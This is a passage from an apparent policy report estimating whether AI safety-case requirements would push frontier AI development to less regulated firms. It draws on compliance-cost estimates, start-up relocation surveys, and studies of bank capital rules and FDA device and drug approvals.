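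He used much the same method for the RAISE Act. Chatbots can list the tasks in a bill, but their estimates aren't based on observing a company carry them out, and New York rewrote the law in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Still, the top estimate of 2,810 hours would cost $562,000 at $200 an hour, which is only about 0.1% of the $500 million in revenue at which the law's fullest duties begin.

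Developers may also have to pay for the regulator. A proposed California ballot measure would create a commission to oversee certain frontier companies. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) expected the commission to cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, generally covered by fees, assessments and penalties. If ten companies split a $30 million bill equally, each would pay $3 million, which is more than The Future Society's total estimate for a large model.

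### What a new type of system would add

Some of these costs, such as those of a quality-management system or a form for reporting incidents, are much the same for any model. A new type of system mostly raises the cost of evaluation, because staff and outside experts have to work out which tests are informative before they can run them. If it needed ten times as much evaluation as The Future Society assumed, compliance would take about 8 percent of the total for the smaller model and about half a percent for the larger one. Even that increase would rarely determine whether a large developer went ahead.

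Monitoring costs grow with the amount of computing, and a new architecture could raise or lower them. OpenAI's detectors read a model's internal activity, so a different architecture would probably need new ones. If the system also left no readable reasoning, the investigators would have less to examine, which might make monitoring cheaper but less effective.

Delay is probably the largest part of the novelty premium and the hardest to estimate in money. In August, OpenAI moved work on Astra into more secure environments, and a significant number of tasks had to wait. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the week after August 7. Increases for other models offset about 85 percent of the fall, so the delay mostly set back one project. A small firm with only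 one project could not reassign its staff and chips in this way.

A health start-up interviewed for appliedAI's survey was developing a system to predict dangerous brain pressure in intensive-care patients. Certification under the existing rules for medical devices would cost €300,000 to €400,000, and the start-up expected to wait about 12 months before an assessor could begin. It could not afford the fee for faster processing.

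ACT | The App Association, a lobby group for small technology firms, estimated in 2025 that a small European or British firm loses about $313,000 if it has to wait a year for new AI models. That is almost certainly too high, because the calculation leaves out how much money AI saves a firm. ACT multiplied the firm's operating expenses by the share of firms that save money with AI, the share that face delays, and two other adjustments. The median saving in ACT's own survey was 8.9 percent of costs, and including it reduces the loss to about $28,000.

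None of these estimates compares a new type of system with a variant of a familiar one. The extra cost of assessing a new type of system appears to be unmeasured for AI, so the $20 million in the earlier example could be far too high or far too low.

### Asking firms whether they would leave

In October and November 2022, while the AI Act was still a draft, appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI, and partner organisations surveyed 113 AI start-ups in six EU countries. They asked how the firms would respond to the Act's obligations and let them choose several answers, including "We will stop developing AI solutions" and "We relocate our AI activities to outside the EU". About half of the firms expected the Act to slow their work, and about 16 percent expected it to help them.

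People usually quote the finding that 16 percent were considering stopping or relocating, but the body of the same report gives about 12 percent. The difference may come from the denominator, since 18 answers would be 16 percent of the 113 firms but 13 percent of the 142 answers that appliedAI recorded. Neither figure separates firms that might abandon their work from those that might take it elsewhere, a difference that matters here. The survey also had no time frame, and firms were not asked how likely a move was.

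The appliedAI survey also asked start-ups about their compliance costs, and it printed the Commission's estimate just above the question. Half of those that answered put their costs between €160,000 and €330,000, which appliedAI took as support for the estimate, but many respondents may just have repeated it.

The comments are more informative than the percentages. The health start-up was seriously considering giving up high-risk medical work to concentrate on its software for the creative arts. The firm would stay where it was, and patients would go without the product unless someone else built it, so this would be neither relocation nor displacement. One investor said it had already moved its first significant investment in a high-risk European AI start-up to the United States because of the regulatory risk.

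CCIA Europe's *79% of Tech Founders Hit by Regulatory Friction* (2026) reports a more recent survey that covered all EU digital rules. The start-up organisation DutchBasecamp surveyed 155 founders between February and June 2026. Of these, 24 percent were considering moving their headquarters or had already done so, mainly because of regulation, and 45 percent had paused or cancelled features. CCIA Europe is an industry lobby, and DutchBasecamp recruited founders partly through its own network. CCIA Europe says the results are not an estimate for all European start-ups.

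In ACT's surveys of more than 1,000 small firms, 58 percent of European and British AI developers reported launch delays because of regulation, compared with 44 percent of American developers. More than a third of the European and British developers had also removed or weakened features to comply. The difference of 14 percentage points is a better guide to the burden of European and British rules than the 58 percent, although the two groups of firms may differ in other ways.

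### Who actually moves

Far fewer start-ups seem to move than talk about moving. ITPro's *Startup founders lament 'regulatory friction' despite EU simplification efforts* compares the 24 percent with a finding by the Commission's research centre that 3.3 to 4.3 percent of venture-backed start-ups had relocated their headquarters. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different firms and periods, and the 24 percent includes some firms that had already moved.

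Founders also talk about leaving for other reasons. Silicon Canals' *Promising Dutch startups eye relocation abroad* describes a survey that asked 45 recently funded Dutch start-ups about their general prospects, not AI rules in particular. Thirty-seven percent thought they would probably relocate within two years.

Firms that did move say they went mainly for access to markets and funding. For the European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2026), consultants collected 71 usable interviews with founders and executives in digital technology, biotechnology and clean technology. More flexible regulation was among the next most common reasons. American investors often want a company to be based in the United States, which the bank called "the most significant immediate trigger for relocation", according to Science|Business' *Targeted tax incentives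 and labour reform*. Because the consultants chose firms that had moved, the interviews can't show what share of firms regulation drives out.

All the firms interviewed kept their technical and research staff in the EU. Moving a headquarters in this way changes who owns the company and where it raises money, but not necessarily which rules it must follow. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the duties apply to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. To avoid them, a company would have to give up its European customers as well as move out of the EU.

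Large developers have found it hard to leave a regulated market. In May 2023, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave. It stayed, and later wrote a safety framework partly to meet the European rules. But the Act changed before legislators adopted it, so nobody knows what OpenAI would have done under the version Altman was criticising.

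Later warnings are also hard to test, even if they are sincere, because the law may change before companies act on them. Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025) reported on a letter in which dozens of start-ups and investors warned that companies could leave Europe. The EU later postponed some of the Act's deadlines, as CCIA Europe acknowledges, although the duties on general-purpose models began on schedule.

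Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice in July 2025, accusing the EU of overreach. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that a provider that does not sign can show by other means that it complies with the AI Act, so Meta still had the same underlying duties. Its refusal is evidence that it disliked the Code's terms, but not that it moved any work.

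Surveys and public threats are reasonably good evidence of which duties firms resent, and the complaints are consistent in direction. They are poor evidence of how many firms will leave, since respondents lose nothing by exaggerating and may get a weaker law if they do. None of these surveys included a question about whether an uncovered developer would take up an abandoned project, so they cannot be used to estimate a displacement rate. Many also polled firms that such laws may not cover. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only build on other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York's law.

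The surveys might understate how strongly developers would respond to a safety case required before training, because most of the rules they asked about apply when a firm sells or uses a product. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that firms facing such rules might launch elsewhere first and enter the EU later, but that research would probably move out of the EU if the rules applied to research and development.

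## What happened when bank capital rules tightened, and how far the comparison reaches

Economists have measured a displacement rate for bank lending. Banks report their loans to regulators, so researchers can see which lenders cut back after a requirement rose and which lent more in response.

### Why a higher requirement makes a bank loan dearer

A bank funds its loans mostly with deposits and other debt, and partly with its owners' money, which is called capital or equity. When borrowers fail to repay, the owners lose their money first, so a bank with more capital can take bigger losses before its depositors, or the government that insures them, lose anything.

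Suppose, using invented figures, that a bank lends a company $100. The bank's owners expect a return of 10 percent a year, and its depositors accept 2 percent. A nonbank lender has no insured deposits and pays 2.5 percent on its debt. No rule sets how much capital it must hold, and the people who fund it are satisfied with $4 of capital behind a $100 loan.

| Lender of $100 | Owners' money | Debt | Yearly cost of owners' money | Yearly cost of debt | Total yearly cost |
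|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, 8 percent requirement | $8 | $92 | $0.80 | $1.84 | $2.64 |
| Bank, 12 percent requirement | $12 | $88 | $1.20 | $1.76 | $2.96 |
| Nonbank lender, in both cases | $4 | $96 | $0.40 | $2.40 | $2.80 |

The higher requirement adds 32 cents to the bank's cost and nothing to the nonbank lender's. The bank goes from 16 cents cheaper than the nonbank lender to 16 cents more expensive, so a borrower who compares prices has a reason to switch. The bank could also keep its $8 of capital and lend less, since $8 supports $100 of loans under an 8 percent requirement but only about $67 under a 12 percent requirement.

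Regulators usually weight loans by risk. A $100 loan counts as $100 at a risk weight of 100 percent, but as only $65 at a weight of 65 percent. At the lower weight, the bank would need only $7.80 of capital to meet the 12 percent requirement for this loan, and its cost would fall to about $2.62.

All this depends on owners' money costing a bank more than debt. A theorem by Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller implies that, under ideal conditions, the mix of the two does not change the bank's total funding cost, because a bank with more capital is safer and its owners should accept a lower return. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, argue that real conditions are not ideal, because taxes favour debt and investors who cannot judge a bank's health tend to underpay for new shares in a healthy one. Some economists still doubt that the extra cost is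 large.

Aiyar and colleagues add that a requirement reduces total lending only if it changes what banks do and other lenders do not replace all the lost loans. Much the same conditions apply to a safety-case rule. If a developer would have done the whole assessment anyway, requiring it adds no cost and gives nobody a reason to move.

### A third of the lost lending in Britain

From 1998 to 2007, Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) set a separate minimum capital requirement for each bank, ranging from 8 to 23 percent of risk-weighted assets. The requirements were confidential, but Aiyar and colleagues had access to them for 104 banks.

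The FSA set a bank's capital requirement mostly by judging how the bank was organised and how it reported its affairs. If the FSA had instead raised requirements because loans were going bad, the affected banks would probably have lent less anyway, and the rule would have looked more powerful than it was. Aiyar and colleagues found that changes in loan write-offs did not predict changes in the requirement. They also allowed for loan demand, using employment growth in the industries each bank lent to.

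When a bank's requirement rose by one percentage point, its lending growth fell by a total of 5.7 to 8 percentage points. Banks seem to have met the new ratio by lending less, since the amount of capital they held did not rise significantly.

Foreign banks in Britain could operate through a subsidiary, which is a separate company, or through a branch, which is legally part of the parent bank. The FSA set capital requirements for subsidiaries, but branches followed their home countries' rules, typically a flat 8 percent. The study covers 173 branches.

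For each branch, Aiyar and colleagues looked at regulated banks that lent to the same industries. When higher requirements cut those banks' lending growth by 1 percent, the branch's lending growth rose by about 3 percent. But branches were small. The average one lent £630 million a quarter, compared with £9.5 billion for the average regulated bank, so the share replaced was roughly:

3.0 × (0.63 / 9.5) × (173 / 104) ≈ 0.33

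This is a displacement rate of about a third. Borrowers may have replaced some of the other two thirds by borrowing abroad or selling bonds, which the study does not count. Aiyar and colleagues therefore consider their figure a likely lower bound, although they think branches were the main substitute.

The calculation is rough, since it multiplies averages instead of following borrowers from one lender to another. The factor of 3.0 is an average of six estimates, which individually would give displacement rates of 30 to 36 percent. It also reflects what branches did within about a year. Aiyar and colleagues warn against treating it as definitive for other countries, or even for Britain in later years, when branches had a larger market share.

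The setting also made displacement easier. The foreign branches already had staff and customers in Britain, and in four industries they made 40 percent or more of the loans. Supervisors in their home countries still regulated them. The closest equivalent in AI would be a customer switching to an established foreign developer that follows its own country's rules, which is a milder outcome than work moving to an unregulated laboratory.

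### American mortgages, where technology changed too

*Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2017) covers a larger change over a longer period. Nonbank lenders' share of new American home loans rose from about 30 percent in 2007 to 50 percent in 2015. Their share of loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which serves less creditworthy borrowers, was 75 percent in 2015. Firms that dealt with borrowers mainly online accounted for about a quarter of nonbank lending that year.

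Buchak and colleagues compared counties whose banks faced different burdens, to separate the effect of regulation from other causes. Some banks had to meet higher capital requirements, hold more capital against the right to collect mortgage payments, or settle lawsuits over past lending. Others got a new supervisor after the government closed their old one, which had a reputation for being lax. Banks cut back lending in the counties where these burdens were heaviest, and nonbank lenders made up part of the difference.

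Buchak and colleagues then fitted a model of the mortgage market and attributed roughly 60 percent of nonbank growth to regulation and roughly 30 percent to better online technology. Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'* reports up to 55 percent and 35 percent from an earlier draft, so the split depends somewhat on modelling choices. Buchak and colleagues inferred the effect of regulation from interest rates and market shares, so they could have counted another disadvantage of banks as regulation. Their estimate for regulation also covers lawsuits and supervision as well as capital rules.

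The 60 percent is the share of nonbanks' growth that regulation explains. It differs from the displacement rate, which is the share of the loans banks gave up that nonbanks picked up. Suppose the rules lead banks to give up 100 loans and nonbank lenders pick up 30 of them, while technology and other advantages bring nonbanks another 20. Regulation then explains 30 of the 50 new loans, or 60 percent of the nonbanks' growth, but the displacement rate is 30 percent.

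Nonbank lenders grew this fast with a lot of government help. They sold almost all their loans instead of keeping them, and government-backed companies such as Fannie Mae guaranteed most of those loans. In later work on the same market, *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2022) found that nonbanks replaced banks in loans that are easy to sell but were much more limited where the lender had to keep funding the loan. A firm that a rule doesn't cover can apparently still lack the means to do the work.

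### Corporate loans before and during the 2008 crisis

Big companies often borrow through syndicated loans, which several lenders share. *The Rise of Shadow Banking* (Irani, Iyer and colleagues, 2021) used confidential federal records from 1993 to 2014 that show who held each share. It compared banks that held parts of the same loan in the same year, so differences between borrowers could not explain why one bank sold its share and another did not.

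Banks with less capital were more likely to sell their shares of loans, especially loans that had gone bad and so required more capital. Nonbanks bought many of these shares. When the capital of a loan's banks was one standard deviation lower, the nonbank share of the loan was 3.25 percentage points higher, about a seventh above the average share. Irani and colleagues also studied banks that were left unexpectedly short of capital by quirks in the American version of Basel III, the international capital rules that followed the 2008 crisis. Those banks sold more loans too.

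This is good evidence that capital rules affect who holds a loan, but they explain only part of the shift to nonbanks. Nonbanks held about 20 percent of syndicated term loans (loans of a fixed sum) in 1993 and 70 percent in 2014. Their growth accelerated between 2002 and 2006, before the post-crisis rules existed.

The study also found that borrowers with more nonbank funding lost more credit in the 2008 crisis and did not replace it with other syndicated loans. Their loans also fell further in price. A nonbank share one standard deviation higher accounted for about a fifth of the average price fall. These effects were strongest when the nonbanks could lose their own funding quickly, as hedge funds can.

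The shift to nonbank lenders had therefore changed the kind of risk as well as its location. A capital requirement mainly protects a bank against borrowers who don't repay, but here some of the damage came from lenders who ran short of money themselves. Nonbank lending may also reduce borrowing costs or spread risk in ways Irani and colleagues did not examine, so they do not conclude that it is bad overall.

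### Risk that stayed connected to the banks

In 2013, American regulators issued guidance on leveraged loans, which go to companies that already have a lot of debt. *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk* (Kim, Plosser and Santos, 2018) found that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after supervisors had clarified what they wanted. Some of the lending then moved to nonbanks.

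Nonbank leveraged lending nearly doubled in volume after the guidance, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve Bank Report Examines the Effects of US Leveraged Lending Guidance*, a summary of a New York Fed report. Nonbanks made more loans but not larger ones, which suggests they had limited capacity to replace banks.

Kim and colleagues did not find that nonbanks had laxer lending policies. If a third of the risky lending that banks gave up moved to nonbanks, total risk would rise only if that lending became more than three times as risky, and the study gives no evidence of a gap that large. But nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund the new lending. A bank that had stopped making risky loans could therefore still lose money when such loans failed, if it had lent to the nonbank that made them.

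Activity can also leave a regulated bank without leaving the company that owns it. Many American banks belong to holding companies that also own nonbank affiliates, such as consumer lenders and securities dealers. Cetorelli and Kundu (2026), in *Regulatory Arbitrage Within the Firm*, found that when Basel III raised requirements for the banks from 2015, these holding companies moved capital out of the affiliates and into the banks.

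Groups with many affiliates might differ from simpler ones in other ways, so Cetorelli and Kundu used the years in which American states first allowed banks to expand across state lines, mostly decades before Basel III. Groups from states that opened early had more time to acquire affiliates. For each year earlier that a state opened, its groups' banks built up 0.74 percentage points more capital above the minimum after 2015. Banks in groups with affiliates gained 5 to 8 points more than comparable banks without affiliates, while the capital of the group as a whole did not change.

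The affiliates became riskier. They had less capital, and they moved into consumer lending as the quality of their loans fell. Cetorelli and Kundu calculated what would happen if the affiliates lost 5 percent of their assets and the parent had to rebuild their capital. The average group would use 18 percent of its spare capital, and about 4 percent of groups would use all of it.

For a typical group, the rule would still make the bank considerably safer, because the expected cost of rescuing affiliates would cancel only about 8 percent of its gain in capital. For the most exposed groups, that cost would cancel about 71 percent. The findings are preliminary, but they resemble the case in Plantin's model, in which the regulated banks themselves use the unregulated market. They also show that a regulator can oversee the whole group and still leave the incentive in place.

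### The argument in 2026

American officials now use evidence of this kind to argue for lower requirements. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in a speech on May 8 that banks' share of corporate lending had fallen from 48 percent in 2015 to 29 percent in 2025. She sees "no mystery" in the decline and blames some post-crisis requirements that she considers excessive for the risks involved (Bowman 2026, *When Regulation Reshapes Markets*). She supports most of the post-crisis reforms but wants requirements that match risk more closely.

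Regulators had already eased some post-crisis rules by February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bowman Says Banks Need 'Flexibility' to Compete With Non-Banks* (2026). On March 19, they proposed further changes to capital requirements. The risk weight on loans to companies that the lending bank considers investment grade (fairly safe) would generally fall from 100 to 65 percent. In the invented example above, this would make the bank's loan cheaper than the nonbank's again. In June, Federal Reserve testimony to Congress expressed a similar hope that better risk weights would bring community banks back to their traditional lending.

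Bowman is probably too sure of the cause. Irani and colleagues, whom she cites, found that nonbanks were already gaining market share quickly before the crisis. Banks may also never have been willing to make some of the loans. Bowman reports that business development companies, a type of nonbank lender, charge at least four percentage points above a benchmark interest rate on most of their loans, while large banks mostly charge two points or less. Private credit funds, which get most of the attention, provide only about 10 percent of American corporate borrowing.

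She also accepts that some risky loans are better outside banks. A fund whose investors have agreed to leave their money in for years can take a loss without facing a run, and it may use less debt than a bank. This is a reasonable argument that displacement isn't always bad, but the experience of 2008 suggests that it depends on how the nonbank funds itself. Business development companies that let investors withdraw part of their money have recently had a wave of withdrawals.

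Banks' own exposure is harder to judge. Over the past decade, their lending to nonbanks has grown faster than any other category of bank loan. Bowman says these loans generally have good collateral and that losses would have to be abnormally high to endanger banks. But banks report loans to private credit funds under the same industry code as loans to hedge funds and several other kinds of firm, and the Fed plans to require more detail from the largest banks. According to American Banker's *Lawmakers press bank regulators on private credit risks*, regulators see no immediate threat to financial stability but admit they lack a clear view of where the money goes.

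The March proposal will be a useful test if regulators adopt it. If a large amount of corporate lending returns to banks, the requirements probably drove much of it away. A small response would be harder to interpret, since nonbanks may keep customers they have already won. Aiyar and colleagues found weak evidence of this in Britain, where branches responded more to increases in requirements than to reductions.

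### When AI work would move in the same way

Companies that need money have little reason to care who lends it, but they do not accept every substitute lender. Among the transactions that Irani and colleagues traced, about two thirds of the term loans that banks sold went to nonbanks, but 92 percent of the credit lines went to other banks. A credit line is a promise to lend whenever the borrower asks, so the lender has to be able to find the money even in a bad year.

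Buyers of AI are likely to vary in the same way. A hospital or a bank may refuse a system without an accepted safety case at any price, while someone who wants help with an essay may not know whether the system has one. With a new type of system, there may be no covered version. If the large developers drop the design, the alternative is often their older product, which customers already use and may find good enough. Customers who stay with that product would lower the displacement rate.

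Uncovered developers also need the resources to do the work. The foreign branches in Britain could draw on their parent banks' money, and American mortgage lenders could sell loans with a government guarantee. A developer of a new type of AI system needs computing power, money and people who understand the design. It can rent the computing power, up to a point. The knowledge may be harder to get if a covered developer did the early work in secret, unless the researchers leave and take it with them.

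The need for scale could limit a shift to less regulated developers more than it limited the shift to nonbank lenders. Nonbanks took over leveraged lending by making more loans of the usual size, but a developer whose design needs one very large training run usually cannot replace it with many small ones. This limit would matter little for a design whose main attraction is that it needs less computing power.

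How easily regulators can extend the rule also matters. A nonbank lender can grow very large without becoming subject to bank capital requirements, because it takes no insured deposits. But an AI developer that is exempt because of its size loses the exemption once it grows past the coverage threshold. Displacement to small developers is therefore self-limiting, provided that the dangerous stage comes after the threshold. An exemption based on location or product classification could last indefinitely.

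Bank regulators have closed some gaps by agreement. Basel III includes a reciprocity rule for its countercyclical buffer, an extra layer of capital that a country can require during a lending boom. When one country raises the buffer, others are supposed to apply it to their own banks' lending there. Aiyar and colleagues expected this rule to stop the displacement of lending to branches that they had measured. The one-third rate therefore depends on the rules in force at the time, and it could have been much lower under different ones.

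Regulators could also try to set each requirement at a level where avoiding it costs more than complying. *How Shadow Banking Reshapes the Optimal Mix of Regulation* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025) describes a theory in which a fully informed regulator does this and no avoidance takes place. In the same theory, a regulator that does not know what avoidance costs will sometimes set the requirement too high and trigger avoidance. Bank regulators still make such mistakes with a long history of detailed reports to work from, and an AI regulator would have to guess what it costs to build a system that nobody has built before.

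### Where a safety case differs from capital

Bank capital absorbs a loss whatever caused it, even if nobody at the bank understood the loan. A safety case helps through what the developer learns by making it and through the dangerous systems it stops or changes, but it doesn't absorb losses that still occur. When a loan moves to a nonbank, the bank's capital no longer covers it, though the new lender's investors may absorb the losses instead. But nobody gains the knowledge a safety case would have produced if a new AI system moves to a developer that does no assessment.

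Other developers can reuse knowledge, though, if the first one shares it. The first safety case for an unfamiliar architecture might require a new set of tests, and the second could start from those tests. The novelty premium could therefore shrink over time, and displacement with it, although every developer would have a reason to let another go first. Bank capital requirements don't ease in this way, because a bank's thousandth loan to a given type of borrower ties up as much capital as its first.

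Another difference is that a capital requirement raises the cost of each loan roughly in proportion to the loan's size, while the cost of a safety case is largely fixed. Banking studies therefore provide little evidence about whether AI work would become concentrated among large covered developers.

A displacement rate also makes more sense for lending than for new kinds of AI system. One company's loan is much like another's, and a third of £1 billion is still a useful amount of lending. But only two or three teams in the world may be able to build a particular new type of AI system, and if a covered developer gives up, either one of them builds it or none does. An average rate of one third across many such projects might still mean something, but it would be a poor forecast for the single project a regulator was worried about.

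The biggest difference is who bears the loss. If a private credit fund makes bad loans, its investors lose money first, and wider damage depends on how much the fund has borrowed and from whom. That is why Bowman can sensibly prefer to have some risky loans outside the banking system. The same preference would make no sense for an AI system that could help someone start an epidemic, because a failure could harm people who had never dealt with the developer, and the developer's investors could not absorb the loss.

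The comparison with lending is closer for more ordinary harms, such as bad financial advice from a chatbot, because the damage falls mostly on the developer's own customers, and a smaller developer has fewer of them. The banking evidence is therefore most useful for these harms, although safety-case advocates worry about them least.

### Whether large AI companies fund the firms outside the rules

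The banks that cut back on leveraged loans may have helped finance the firms that replaced them. Large AI, cloud and chip companies could likewise support small, less regulated developers, since they have money to invest and control much of the computing power those developers need.

Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, has such links. Reuters reported in April 2025 that Alphabet and Nvidia had invested in it. Google's cloud business had just agreed to supply it with chips. The laboratory had no product on sale, so its revenue was presumably far below the $500 million at which California's fullest duties begin.

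The reported investment is not evidence of displacement, although it looks a little like a bank lending to a private credit fund. The investment came five months before California enacted SB 53, which in any case does not require a safety case. Large companies also have ordinary reasons to back a small laboratory, such as a share of the profits or a new customer for their chips. To show displacement, a researcher would need to find that this kind of funding grew after a rule took effect and paid for work the investors would otherwise have done themselves.

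Bowman objects that current capital rules treat banks more favourably when they lend to a private credit fund than when they lend directly to a creditworthy company, which rewards them for using a go-between. A safety-case rule would create a similar incentive if a large developer had to assess a new design that it built itself but could hold a stake in an exempt firm building the same design. SB 53 partly prevents this by counting the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control. A minority stake usually gives no control, so the exempt firm would usually not count as an affiliate.

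AI suppliers have less reason than banks to worry about what their customers do. A bank that lends to a careless nonbank may not get its money back. American Banker reports Bowman saying that banks have tightened their standards for such loans because of concerns about how carefully nonbanks lend. A cloud company gets paid for its chips whether or not the resulting system is safe, and an investor can lose no more than its stake. But a cloud company can see how much computing power a customer uses, which could give an AI regulator better information about the largest projects than the Fed now has about private credit.

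## Statistical studies of safety approval for new devices, drugs and crops

Makers of medical devices, drugs and genetically modified crops, unlike banks, have for decades had to pay a largely fixed sum for an assessment before they could sell a new kind of product. Regulators record who got approval and when, and economists have used these records to study whether new kinds of product face a heavier burden and whether that changes who develops them.

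### Two routes to the American device market

American law sorts medical devices into three classes (Rogers 2025, *Regulating the Innovators*). Makers of low-risk Class I devices generally only have to register with the FDA. Makers of Class II devices usually have to show that their device is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one. Class III devices need full approval, which generally requires clinical evidence. In a survey of 204 mostly young firms, the average cost of dealing with the FDA was $24 million for the Class II route and $75 million for full approval.

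The Class II route resembles a safety case that compares a variant with its predecessor. A markedly new device has no predecessor, so the FDA puts it in Class III by default, although since 1997 its maker has been able to ask for a lower class. The $51 million difference doesn't reflect the added cost of novelty alone, because Class III also includes familiar but dangerous devices. The cheaper route may also give less assurance. In 2011, the US Institute of Medicine judged that it was not enough to ensure safety.

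### The first device in a category waits longest

Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) gives a closer estimate of the extra review time for new kinds of device. It compares the first high-risk device in a category, such as the first coronary stent, with the second. In approvals from 1977 to 2007, the first device spent 7.2 months (34 percent) longer under review, which implies roughly 28 months for the first and 21 for the second.

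Stern put the cost of the delay at 7 percent or more of a company's total spending to bring such a device to market. Fierce Biotech's *Study: Device industry suffers from first-mover disadvantage* gives the amounts as $6.7 million for the delay and $94 million in total. Stern (2014), a conference version of *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, had instead put the loss at about 8 percent of the product's expected lifetime revenue, which would be far more money for a successful device. Both figures are rough estimates that cover only the extra review time. A pioneer may also spend more on working out which trials to run before it applies.

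Stern found that technological novelty had little to do with approval times. Many of the long delays involved devices in new product categories that used technology the FDA already knew. The difficulty seems to have been procedural. According to the Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, firms were unsure what data to collect, and the FDA was unsure how to assess the results.

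Stern looked at nine types of device for which the FDA had published guidance on what an application should contain and how the agency would evaluate it. After the guidance came out, approval times for later applicants fell by about 40 percent, or 6.1 months. Some of this might have happened anyway if the FDA tends to write guidance once it understands a device. But the result fits the suggestion that the second safety case for an unfamiliar AI architecture would take less time than the first, and that a regulator could bring about that reduction sooner by publishing what it had learned.

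AI developers probably can't count on as large a saving. A clinical trial can show whether patients do better with an implant even if it is new to the reviewers. Nobody has an equally general test for whether an AI system could cause a catastrophe, so part of the premium for a new architecture would come from gaps in the science, which guidance cannot fill.

Small firms were less likely to introduce a new type of device. Private companies with revenue below $500 million made 14 percent of the follow-on devices but only 7 percent of the pioneering ones. In the 2014 version, financially constrained firms' share was 25 to 52 percent lower among pioneers than among followers, depending on how Stern defined financial constraint. A long wait for approval is harder on a firm with little money, but so are running trials and persuading doctors to try something new, and Stern claims only that the pattern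 is consistent with higher costs for such firms. The approval records also leave out firms that gave up before getting a device approved, so they can't show how many pioneering devices never reached the market.

### What happened when the FDA asked for less

Rogers studied the effect of reducing the same burden by comparing types of device that the FDA moved to a lower class with similar types that it did not move. The FDA moved 12 types from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. Patents and new devices then rose by 140 percent or more. The number of firms entering the device market for the first time rose by 600 percent, though from a base of only one firm per device type every ten years.

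The firms with the least experience of FDA procedures increased their submissions by about 850 percent, compared with about 50 percent for the most experienced. Patents also rose most among the smallest firms. Rogers checked whether large companies had set up the new firms as subsidiaries to limit their liability, and found that only one of 20 new makers of spinal implants was a subsidiary. This is better evidence than Stern's that approval costs keep small firms out, because the burden changed while the type of device stayed the same.

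The evidence on safety is mixed. Rogers found no consistent change in serious injuries after devices moved from Class III to Class II, although his preferred comparison suggested more hospitalizations. After devices moved from Class II to Class I, hospitalizations fell by 61 to 71 percent. His explanation is that makers could no longer defend themselves in lawsuits partly by pointing to their compliance with FDA requirements, so they had to worry more about paying damages. In a later round of deregulation, makers had no such defence to lose, and safety did not improve. Small firms improved less than large ones, which fits Gillette and Krier's point that a firm with few assets can ignore part of the harm it might cause.

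These were all established devices that the FDA had come to consider fairly safe, and Rogers warns that his estimates do not apply to radically new technologies. He also found that easing the rules early in a device's life could raise the risk, because makers and regulators were still learning how it failed. He estimated that safety improved only for device types that were more than about 30 years old when they left Class III. That figure is rough, but all large language models are much younger.

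European rules have been studied less in this way. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* notes that, until recently, the claim that delays under the EU's current device rules reduce innovation rested largely on firms' own reports. Two contributions from 2026 add an economic model and another survey of manufacturers, but neither follows devices before and after a rule change the way Rogers did.

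### New drugs after 1962

The most famous study of approval costs concerns the 1962 drug amendments, which Congress passed after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the existing law, which already required proof of safety, but companies had given it to some doctors for experimental use. The amendments required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. They also gave the FDA control over human trials and removed its deadline for objecting to a drug.

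Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs whose single active ingredient nobody had sold before. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the 1962 amendments, Peltzman fitted a model to data from 1948 to 1962. It predicted the number of new drugs from the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already developed. The model predicted about 41 a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole decline to the amendments.

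He concluded that patients lost far more from the missing drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones, and estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases. This estimate excludes any gain in safety, which he addressed elsewhere.

Peltzman's figures also show that variants of familiar drugs (new combinations of old ingredients and new brands of existing drugs) fell from 298 a year to 94, a drop of 68 percent, compared with 61 percent for new chemical entities. The heavier burden therefore did not push companies from new types of drug towards variants, even though the novelty premium might suggest it would. One likely reason is that the amendments targeted drugs of doubtful value, many of them minor variants, and required companies to prove that these worked too. An AI rule that approved variants on the basis of an earlier safety case would burden them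 less.

Grabowski and Vernon (1977), in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, looked at which companies were still introducing new drugs. ("Ethical" was the industry's word for prescription drugs.)

| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical entities | 233 | 93 | 76 |
| Firms that introduced at least one | 51 | 34 | 23 |
| Four largest firms' share of new-drug sales | 24.0% | 25.0% | 48.7% |
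| Four largest firms' share of all drug sales | 26.5% | 24.0% | 26.1% |

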